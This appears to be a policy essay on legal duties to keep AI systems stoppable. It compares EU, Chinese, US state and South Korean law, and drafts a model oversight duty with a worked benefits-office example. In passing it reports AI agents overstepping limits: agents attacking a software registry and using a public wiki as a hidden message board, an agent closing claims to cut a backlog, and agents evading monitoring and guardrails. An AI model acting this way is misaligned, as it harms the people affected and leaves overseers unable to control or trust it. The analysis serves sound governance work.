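A ban needs evidence about a whole category of systems, and the category has to be clear enough to obey. A company usually knows whether it is selling a system for social scoring, but it may learn what a new model can do only after training it, when it might already have broken the law. A list of precursor traits would help if tests could detect them early in training. If the list is too broad, it could cover useful systems that people control quite well, a concern expressed in Reason's title. A US law would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority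 for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which a company can recognise while it is happening.

### Learning too late

Authorities cannot stop an AI system over a danger they don't know about. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's agents attacked the software distribution service RubyGems in May 2026, but the public learned of it only when researchers published their findings on 11 September. Cornelißen also cites a report that OpenAI's leaders knew about another incident, in which agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board, for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on that incident, so it is unclear whether the authorities learned of it before the public did.

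Limited staffing is a further problem. The Next Web put the unit that exercises the Commission's new powers at 36 people. Even if all of them worked only on the more than 30 companies questioned in August, there would be about one person per company.

Access has improved, however. IAPP reported in the spring that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, about its Mythos model, reportedly because of short notice. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and several US states are introducing their own reporting duties. The prospect of a fine makes failing to report more expensive, but only if someone can discover the failure. An open letter that Uuk describes argues that the EU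 needs the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, since the most demanding duties rest on those declarations.

The objection that authorities learn of problems too late is weaker when applied to a power to stop or restrict the claims software. The software's harm builds up over months, and claimants, caseworkers and appeal bodies can all see parts of it. An authority that learns of a fault in the third month can still protect families it would have affected in the fourth. But an attack by hundreds of agents may be over in a day, so the developer has to stop it, and the authority has to check beforehand that the developer can.

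### Standards that providers write

In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026), Cofone argues that authorities may end up judging providers by the providers' own rules. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so providers have to decide for themselves what counts as an acceptable error rate or an adequate human review, and they record their answers in their documentation. When the first disputes arise, courts and regulators will probably consult those records because they have nothing else, and a company's own choices can then become what the law requires.

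Cofone illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used an algorithm to score claims for fraud risk, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. There was no published standard for error rates or human review that could have forced a correction before the harm built up. Cofone argues that a rule works only if a regulator can use it to measure a provider against something other than the provider's own choices.

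Article 79 has a weakness because it makes a corrective order depend on a breach. If the law sets no limit on how often software may wrongly accuse people, the software company can point to its own threshold and say that it complied. Leading AI companies are also trying to widen industry's role by pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

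Three things limit the damage. Article 82 lets authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. An authority that notifies a national measure under Article 79 can name shortcomings in the standards as the cause. Hennessy, in *European standardization in flux*, finds that the EU has robust ways to interfere in technical standard-setting, although using them might damage the legitimacy of European standards. None of the three supplies the missing error rate. Cofone proposes that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together from the start, and that research funders pay for concepts both can use, but accepts that neither step would close the gap alone.

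An inspector can check some facts without a technical standard, for example by counting how many refusals the office reversed on appeal, or by watching whether caseworkers can clear the day's claims with the software off. The objection is much stronger for requirements such as robustness, because people disagree about how to measure them.

### Abuse of the power to switch off

A government with the power to switch off an AI system can use it for bad reasons, or for good reasons it has not checked. The US dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over supplier restrictions went to court, but an order in June 2026 took effect much faster. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United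 States and Anthropic's own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the flaws this method had revealed were minor and could be found by other public models. Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders cannot check a reason that the government did not publish. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Those commitments could mean that officials had a valid concern, or that Anthropic felt pressure to agree because its main product was offline.

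The directive had almost none of the features that make a power to stop an AI system legitimate. Anthropic had no hearing beforehand and no published reasons it could respond to, and its customers had no time to prepare. A benefits office that relied on Fable 5 for its software would have lost access on a Friday evening. Yet Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

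Under the EU's market surveillance regulation, authorities must give exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the operator at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that model providers have the same rights against the Commission. Other member states can object to a national measure, so a government that wanted to use one to punish a company would have to persuade them or avoid their notice. China's authorities may also suspend projects they have reviewed, but the courts there are far weaker. The EU safeguards still have gaps, since authorities can skip the hearing in urgent cases and Article 93 sets no end date for a restriction. Requiring a suspension to lapse unless the authority renews it with published reasons would reduce both risks.

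### Models that people have copied

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic or its partners controlled the computers the model ran on. A recall order for a downloadable model would be much less effective, because the provider cannot retrieve the copies and someone determined to misuse one would ignore a recall notice.

An order can still reduce how many people use such a model. Large websites that host the file, cloud companies that run it and firms that build it into products are easy to find and have a lot to lose. National authorities can also give orders directly to deployers, so the city office would have to stop using a recalled system even if the file stayed on its computers. This may be enough for a model whose main danger is that it sorts claims badly, because most of the harm comes from organisations that obey the law.

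Recall comes too late for a model that could help a single person carry out a serious attack. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore strongest for highly capable downloadable models, because a mistaken release cannot be reversed. But requiring approval would delay researchers and small firms that want to run a model without depending on a supplier, and a wrong refusal might go unnoticed. An authority could reduce these problems by requiring approval only above a certain level of dangerous capability, and by letting the provider offer the model on its own computers first, where either the provider or the authority could still switch it off.

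## How existing laws word the duty

An order to stop or recall an AI system comes after something has gone wrong. Until then, whether people can still control the system depends on standing duties and how legislators word them. A usable duty must specify who must act, what they must do, how often, what record they must keep and what follows a breach, because a law that merely required AI to "remain under human control" would give the head of the benefits office nothing definite to do. The EU, China, several US states and South Korea have each specified some of these five things.

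### The provider's duties under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's main rule on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and disregard its output, remain aware of automation bias, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. For example, the company behind the claims software might build the stop button and write in its instructions that a second caseworker should check every refusal.

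Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether two people confirmed a match than whether caseworkers can "effectively" oversee a claims system.

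The European Commission's *Article 9* adds a duty to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider data from actual use, adopt measures, and review this work regularly. That resembles a continuing duty to keep the system controllable, but it covers only risks that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce. It covers a misleading screen but probably not a city's failure to replace its retiring caseworkers, even though that failure may do more than any screen to make the system impossible to switch off. Article 9 also requires tests before release, against thresholds fixed in advance, but sets no date for repeating them.

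An update needs a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". The amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that describes its future updates broadly at the start may therefore be able to make many of them without a new assessment.

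The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether it still complies. *Recital 155* mentions systems that continue to learn as one reason for this. Such monitoring could well detect an update that wrongly refuses claims, but it would not detect that caseworkers had forgotten how to sort claims by hand, because the provider doesn't have to evaluate whether its customer can work without the system.

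### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the benefits office's own procedural duties. The office must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them, and must not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

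The duty to suspend use is the most demanding. If the office has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. But nothing in Article 26 requires the office to prepare for this. An office without experienced caseworkers could be legally required to suspend the software but unable to do so without causing claimants to miss their rent.

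Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring preparation. Before first use, public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe what they will do if the risks materialise. A careful office would include a fallback, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test it.

The logs have a similar gap, because they can show what the software did with each claim but not whether anyone could have sorted the claim without it. An office that kept logs for only six months and reviewed its use of the system once a year could already have deleted half of the logs it needed.

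According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties*, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers face the same maximum for breaching Article 16, which makes them responsible for meeting requirements such as Articles 9 and 14, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a software company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so the benefits office might face no fine at all, and the authorities would then have to rely on orders.

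Under amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, the AI Office supervises providers that develop both the model and the system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and the courts. In the version from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office can fine a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. These rules would not affect the software company in the example, because it builds on another firm's model.

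### Deciding not to use the system

Article 14 comes close to protecting the choice of whether to use AI. The person overseeing the system must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply software that lets the caseworker set its mark aside, but it does not give her a right to do so. If her manager forbids it, she cannot rely on Article 14, because it does not bind the manager. Article 26 gives her a better argument, since an office that assigns oversight to her must also give her the authority to exercise it. An office that lowered her performance score every time she overrode the software would have difficulty showing that she had that authority.

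The words "in any particular situation" limit the choice to a single claim, or perhaps to a short period when the software is plainly malfunctioning. They do not cover a decision to stop using the system permanently, which belongs to the council or the head of the office. The council or head is free to make that decision because the Act does not require anyone to adopt AI. But the Act does little to ensure that they can still carry it out after ten years of relying on the software.

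### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

The Act requires providers to specify oversight measures for deployers, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". On their reading, Article 26 requires deployers only to appoint competent overseers, observe the system passively, and suspend its use when a risk appears. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but think this does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. If they are right, the software company could prescribe a second check of every refusal and the benefits office could ignore it.

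The text partly supports them. Article 14 mentions measures that are appropriate for the deployer to implement, but it binds the provider. Article 26 does not plainly require deployers to implement those measures. It also ties monitoring to the instructions for use, so if the provider writes little about monitoring, the deployer has little monitoring to do.

But their conclusion is too strong. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, and under Article 13 the instructions must contain the human oversight measures. An office that skipped the second check would not be following the instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That clause would make little sense if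 deployers could choose not to implement the measures. Public bodies must also describe in their Article 27 assessment how they implement human oversight according to the instructions.

The better reading is that deployers must carry out the measures in the instructions but may decide how to staff and organise them. This still leaves deployers a lot of discretion. The office could give the second caseworker 20 seconds for each refusal and maintain that it had followed the instructions. Providers that want to sell their products also have a reason to prescribe measures that cost their customers little. The European Commission could remove some of the doubt in the guidelines on Article 26 that the 2026 amendments require it to issue.

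Gardhouse and colleagues make a broader criticism of Article 14 that is harder to answer. They argue that it assumes people can follow an AI agent's behaviour as it happens, and can halt or reverse its actions. In one of their examples, an experiment at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A stop button would have prevented further mistakes but would not have reversed the earlier ones. They also point out that a system's provider needs detailed knowledge of the underlying model to design good oversight, and that the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a systemic risk but does not discuss emergency stops for agents.

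### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and access to benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the main reason was that technical standards were late, which left companies unsure how to show that they complied. Article 72 was not itself postponed, but it has nothing to apply to until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect.

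The benefits office may have even longer. The Act will apply to a system that is on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline is in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so the duties would apply immediately to a claims system that first came onto the market in 2028. Cooley lists 2030 as a new deadline for all high-risk systems that public authorities use, but the original Act of 2024 contained the same date.

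Under this exemption, a provider can keep an old product outside the rules until 2030 by leaving its design unchanged, which discourages improvements as well as harmful updates. The 2030 date would stay the same even if the office lost every caseworker who knows how to sort claims by hand.

### China's ethics reviews

In spring 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures for the ethics review of AI that set a maximum interval between reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) dates their adoption to 20 March. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation.

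The measures cover AI research, development and "other activities" that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order. A company, university or hospital that does such work must set up an ethics committee, and must use an outside service centre if the committee cannot do the job. The person in charge of a project submits a plan with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee then normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it.

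Controllability is one of six headings that Article 15 lists for the committee to examine. Under that heading, the committee considers whether the system is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, and whether the organisation has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. A system with a working stop button could therefore still fall short if nobody has planned for an emergency. But Article 15 doesn't specify how much control is enough or who counts as a user, so a committee could approve software that caseworkers can correct but only the supplier can stop.

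Approval does not last indefinitely. The person in charge must report changes in the risks, and the committee must conduct follow-up reviews, generally no more than 12 months apart. It can suspend or end the project if necessary. Three kinds of development are on a special list:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
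- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

For systems on the list, outside experts re-examine the committee's approval, and follow-up reviews generally take place at least every six months, as an official explanation in China Electronics News confirms. The list probably covers a system that adjusts hospital patients' medication by itself, but probably not software that sorts benefit claims.

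An older set of science ethics rules, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, sets out what a follow-up review must cover (translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, 2025). The committee examines how the organisation has carried out its plan, whether it has put the risk controls in place, and how the risks may have changed. This is better than confirming each year that an approval is on file. But if a project has not changed much, two members can do a simplified review. Authority drift happens without any change to the plan, so it could easily pass through the simplified procedure.

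The reviews may also take place in the wrong organisation, because whoever carries out the AI activity, usually a developer, is responsible for them. The software company's committee could examine every update to the claims system but would not see how many experienced caseworkers the city still employed. A city that only used the finished product might have no reviews of its own, depending on how the authorities interpret "other activities".

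The measures set no fine for missing a review and, for breaches, refer to penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. There is also little practice to judge the measures by. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry was starting a pilot in selected provinces to find out how the reviews could work.

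### How independent a committee can be

An in-house committee that can end a project has more power than the advisory committees Frimpong describes, which have no veto. But it would be using that power against its own employer.

The older rules are meant to protect it. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from other organisations, and members with a conflict of interest must step aside. At least five must attend a full meeting, and a decision requires two-thirds of those present. At a meeting of five, approval therefore takes four votes, so two members can block a project.

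If the same rule also applies to suspensions, which the text leaves unclear, two members loyal to the management could keep a dangerous project running after approval. The rules set no minimum number of outsiders, so a committee of seven could have five employees whose careers depend on the company. The company also provides the committee's staff and money. The chair chooses the two members for a simplified review, although the case goes to a full meeting if there is any doubt or disagreement.

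Outside checks partly make up for this. Members of a committee may not join the expert panel that re-examines its decisions, and a service centre may not both review and re-examine the same project. But expert re-examination is limited to the listed activities, and a project may skip it if another approval scheme already includes ethics requirements. Organisations must send the authorities annual reports on their committees but need not publish them, so the public cannot see how often committees have suspended a project, which would be the best evidence of their independence. The committees will probably notice problems that outsiders would miss but struggle to stop a product that makes money.

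The authorities behind the committees have their own interests. When experts re-examine systems that can influence public opinion, this protects the government's control over public debate at least as much as anyone's control over AI.

### From full shutdown to published frameworks

The main American state laws on advanced AI place duties on the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, had the clearest requirement. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every version derived from it, if the developer controlled them.

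Besides this design duty, the bill required the developer to write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, review its safety procedures every year, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for later breaches.

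SB 1047 also required developers to consider how a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its drafters evidently saw that people can become too dependent on a system to switch it off safely. But the bill placed this duty only on developers and did not require their customers to prepare for a shutdown. A full shutdown would have stopped the benefits office's software and everything else that ran on the developer's model, but not copies of the model that other people had downloaded.

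Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. His objection is fair in the case of the benefits office, where a small model that sorts claims can do more harm than a large one that drafts letters. That is a reason to add duties for deployers, but not to let developers train the largest models without being able to stop them.

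Since January 2026, California's next law, SB 53, has required frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law sets fines of up to $1 million for a breach and contains no shutdown requirement.

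The framework has to cover some aspects of control, such as the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, but the developer decides what to promise. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer states that it can shut down any model within an hour and turns out to be unable to, but a developer that never made such a statement commits no breach by being unable to shut down a model. Cofone identified the same problem in the EU, where companies also end up being judged by their own rules.

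New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold, gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

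Auditors could find that a developer has not tested a safeguard for years, even if no accident has happened to prompt an incident report. But if they measure a developer against its own framework, they can find only failures to follow it, so a developer whose framework has no shutdown plan would pass.

### South Korea's duty of supervision

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes human oversight a separate duty. Under Article 34, businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, or products and services that use it, must have people manage and supervise the AI. They must also carry out a risk management plan and keep records of their safety measures. High-impact uses include decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for public services, so the Act could well cover a system like the one in the benefits office.

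The Act makes supervision a separate duty but does not set an interval for reviewing it or require anyone to show that they can stop the system. The science ministry can investigate and order a business to end a breach. A business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large company.

### The five questions compared

The table lists the answers in these laws. SB 1047 never took effect, but the table includes it because it had the most explicit duty to be able to stop a model.

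| Law | Who must act? | What must they do? | How often? | What record? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Design it for oversight, manage risks, monitor performance | Throughout the system's life, with no fixed interval | Technical documentation and a monitoring plan | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
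| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, assign overseers, monitor, suspend if there is a risk | During use, with no fixed interval | Logs for at least six months | The same fines, but each state decides about public bodies |
| China's ethics review measures | Organisation carrying out the AI activity | Have a committee approve and review it | Generally at least every 12 months, or 6 for listed activities | Application files and annual reports to authorities | Suspension by the committee, penalties under other laws |
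| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer of a very large model | Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Before training, then yearly reviews and audits | Safety protocol and audit reports | Penalties based on training costs, if there was harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Published framework and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million in California, and for a first violation in New York |
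| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Business offering high-impact AI | Arrange human supervision, manage risks | No fixed interval | Documents on safety measures | Order to correct, then a small fine |

A yearly review, which China requires, may achieve more in practice than the continuous process the EU requires, even though the EU's wording sounds stricter. A missed annual review is easy to prove. If the benefits office has to monitor its system continuously instead, there is no meeting at which someone must decide whether to keep the system. There is also no particular day on which the office has failed to monitor it, so the best evidence of a failure is usually the harm that monitoring would have prevented.

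China and the EU assign the duty to different organisations. China sets dates for its reviews, but most take place at the developer rather than the deployer, which knows whether its staff can still do the work. The EU places duties on the deployer but sets no dates for them. Neither China nor the EU requires a deployer to practise working without its AI system.

The records also mainly cover what developers planned and what their systems did. An inspector would find little in them about whether the city could process claims next week with the software off. To find out, she would have to visit the office and ask someone to switch it off.

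### Who may choose whether to use AI

Most of these provisions govern AI that someone has already decided to use. The EU AI Act does the most to protect the choice of whether to use AI, but mainly for the person overseeing a high-risk system, who must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case. For workers, the Act requires only that an employer inform them before subjecting them to a high-risk system. Member states may adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and may allow collective agreements that do the same, so a union could negotiate a say for caseworkers in whether their office keeps the software.

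China's measures protect a choice at an earlier stage. A committee can refuse to let an AI project begin, periodically decides whether it should continue, and can end it. But its members are usually colleagues of the developers. The measures give no such choice to caseworkers or claimants, and they omit the rights to refuse AI and withdraw from it that appear in China's 2021 ethical norms.

SB 1047 would have preserved the developer's ability, and therefore its choice, to stop. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 govern how large developers manage and disclose risks. None of them helps a customer stop using a model, although a published framework may help a customer decide whether to start. South Korea's Article 34 requires people to supervise high-impact AI but leaves the decision to use it to whoever offers or buys it.

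The right under EU data protection law to avoid certain solely automated decisions offers a claimant more than the AI Act does. But it has exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and it does not apply if a caseworker has a real part in the decision. If a claimant's file goes through the sorting software and then to a conscientious caseworker, she would learn that the office uses AI but could not insist that a person sort her claim.

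## Drafting a duty that can be enforced

A legislature could require the benefits office to stay able to work without its claims software, and could word the requirement so that an inspector can tell whether the office complies. The duty would apply only to deployers whose services people rely on for their income, health or safety. With figures to suit this office, it might read:

1. The deployer names one person who may order the system to stop without anyone else's consent, and a deputy.
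2. Before first use, the deployer records who decided to use the system, for which tasks, for what reasons and instead of which alternatives.
3. The system can take only the actions listed in that decision, and a control outside the AI model blocks all others. A stop order takes effect within one minute. The deployer tests this every three months.
4. The deployer can run the service without the system for five working days and leave no more than 2,500 claims waiting. It holds a drill every year to prove this.
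5. The decision to use the system expires after 12 months unless the deployer reviews and renews it. A deployer that lets it expire may not give the system new tasks, and has 90 days to renew the decision or stop.
6. The deployer holds a review within 30 days if the provider changes the model, its tools or the contract terms, if the number of staff who can do the work by hand falls by more than a tenth, or if the system causes serious harm or fails unexpectedly.
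7. The deployer keeps its decisions, test results and drill figures for five years and publishes the drill figures. An inspector may see all of these and may order a drill without notice.
8. A deployer that fails a drill reports it and has six months to restore its fallback, without a fine. A deployer that skips a drill or review, or falsifies a record, pays a fine, and the regulator may also fine the managers responsible.

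### The failure behind each clause

If the law names nobody, everyone in the office can assume that someone else has the power to stop the system. Reed and colleagues cite a review of online services' risk assessments by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which found that many services had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment. A named person needs the information, time and authority to make a real decision, but even without these, an inspector would at least know whom to ask.

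Without a recorded decision, a trial can become permanent although nobody chose to keep the system. The recorded reasons matter as much as the signature because they let a later reviewer check whether the system did what it was bought to do. If the council wrote that it was buying the software to cut the average wait from ten days to four, a reviewer three years later can check whether the wait fell to four days. The list of permitted actions and the quarterly test guard against a stop order that halts payments but leaves some newer function running.

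The fallback clause is for an office where the off switch works but managers are afraid to use it. The expiry date requires someone to decide whether to keep using the system, which would otherwise continue by default. Early reviews cover what happens between the annual dates, and staff cuts are included as a trigger because no test of the software would detect them.

Public evidence of compliance prevents a duty from existing only on paper. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 45 federal AI requirements in the US. Using public records, the review could confirm that agencies had met some of these requirements, but fewer than 40%. Agencies may have met some of the others, but outsiders could not tell.

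The model clause treats a failed drill leniently to avoid a perverse incentive that Reed and colleagues describe. An organisation that monitors its AI closely produces evidence against itself, so it can end up worse off than one that barely looks and pleads ignorance. Evidence that one regulator demands can also expose the organisation to action by several others. If a failed drill led straight to a fine, the office would have a good reason to hold easy drills. The clause therefore makes it safer to find and report a weakness than not to look.

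### The benefits office loses its power to stop

Suppose 1,200 claims reach the office every working day. Without the software, its 40 trained caseworkers can each handle 20 claims a day, so they clear 800 and leave 400. A five-day shutdown would leave 2,000 claims waiting, which is within the limit of 2,500, so the office passes its January drill.

That spring, the council cuts the trained staff to 25. Daily work hardly changes, because the software still sorts the claims, and the stop control passes every quarterly test. But the caseworkers could now clear only 500 claims a day by hand.

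| Trained staff | Claims cleared per day | Claims left over per day | Waiting after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 35 | 700 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 500 | 700 | 3,500 |

The head of the office can still order a stop, but it can lawfully last only three days. By then 2,100 claims would be waiting, and on the fourth day the total would reach 2,800, which exceeds the legal limit. If the software company needed a week to repair a faulty update, she would have to break the law or switch the faulty system back on. The council was only trying to save money on salaries and never discussed whether to give up the power to stop.

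The next drill reveals the loss without requiring the office to close for a week. The office switches the software off for one day, clears 500 claims and has 700 left over. At that rate, the backlog after five days would be 3,500 claims, which is 1,000 above the limit.

A manager could have predicted this from the staff list, and the early-review clause would have required her to do so within 30 days of the cuts. But her calculation assumes that each caseworker can still handle 20 claims a day. If caseworkers who were out of practice managed only 15, a full staff of 40 would clear 600 a day and leave 3,000 waiting after five days. The staff list would show no shortage, so only a drill would reveal that the office was over the limit.

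One day is a small sample. Caseworkers may tire by the fourth day, or speed up as they remember how to do the work, so an inspector should treat a result close to the limit as doubtful and compare it with performance during any real outage.

A drill also delays claims on purpose, 700 in this case, and some of the families waiting may need the money that week. The office can reduce the harm by handling urgent claims first. It can also hold smaller drills, in which five caseworkers sort 100 claims by hand while the software handles the rest. These delay nobody and measure the caseworkers' speed well, but they don't test whether the whole office can cope, so they can supplement the yearly drill but not replace it.

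To restore its fallback, the office could train ten more people, which would bring it exactly to the limit. It could also reduce the work that a shutdown leaves for people. If 200 of the daily claims are simple renewals that an ordinary program with fixed rules can approve, 1,000 a day remain. The 25 caseworkers clear 500 of those a day, so 2,500 are waiting after five days. The law doesn't need to prescribe either solution, because the drill will show whether the office's choice works.

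### Why reviews need technical limits beside them

Suppose the software company replaces the sorting program with an AI agent and the office tells it to reduce the backlog. Reed and colleagues distinguish the autonomy to set a goal, which only people have, from the autonomy to choose how to reach it, which an agent also has. This agent might find that the quickest way to reduce the backlog is to close claims that are missing a document. If it wrongly closed 5% of claims, that would be 60 a day. A manager who reviewed a sample every Friday might notice the problem at the first review, but 300 families would already have lost their claims.

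Reed and colleagues conclude that an organisation must restrict by technical means what an AI system can do, as well as having policies for reviewing its decisions. They draw mainly on data protection law, which requires organisations to build protection into a system's design. They also describe AI agents as less predictable than employees, which makes reviews less useful. An employee who closes claims wrongly can explain why, and her manager can correct the misunderstanding. An agent's explanation may be false, and one error is weak evidence of whether that agent or a similar one will make it again.

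The model duty therefore ties the system's permitted actions to the recorded decision. If the decision does not list closing claims, the agent's account in the claims database has no permission to close one, whatever the agent concludes about the backlog. A manager who wants to add that permission has to change the decision under her own name.

One objection is that agents can get round such limits, and Reed and colleagues themselves warn that training may lead agents to develop strategies for evading monitoring and guardrails. This is a good argument against relying on written instructions to the agent, but a weaker one against withholding a permission in a separate database, although a capable agent might find a flaw there too. Limits can also be wrong from the start, for example if the list lets the agent mark claims as "inactive" and the payment system treats inactive claims as closed.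 The office would need a review to discover that.

Reed and colleagues want oversight while a system is running, with live access to logs, clear routes for reporting problems and possibly the authority to suspend use. In the benefits office, whoever watches the logs must therefore be able to reach the person who can stop the system.

### Exit plans under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. Under Article 28 (European Union, 2022), firms must be able to leave a contract without disrupting their business, breaching their regulatory duties or harming the service to clients. They must identify alternatives, plan the transition and document their exit plans, which must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

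According to the text on EUR-Lex, DORA also lets authorities order firms, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with certain risks. Before deciding, authorities must consider whether the suspension would endanger the firm's operations, and they must give firms time to carry out their exit plans. Inspectors can visit a firm and question its representatives, and penalties can apply to members of its management body.

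Most of this would work for the benefits office. Personal penalties are especially useful for a public body, because a fine on the office itself would come out of the budget that pays its caseworkers. Giving the office time to carry out an exit plan is also sensible, as long as an authority can still order an immediate stop when the system is doing more harm than a shutdown would.

But a bank can satisfy DORA by moving to another supplier. If the benefits office replaced one claims program with another, it would escape a bad supplier but still be unable to work without AI. Changing suppliers also takes weeks or months, while a faulty update may force the office to stop using the system the same day. An AI duty therefore needs to require a drill with the system off as well as an exit plan. An inspector can also enforce a yearly date and a limit on the backlog much more easily than the phrase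 "sufficiently tested".

### Continuing airworthiness

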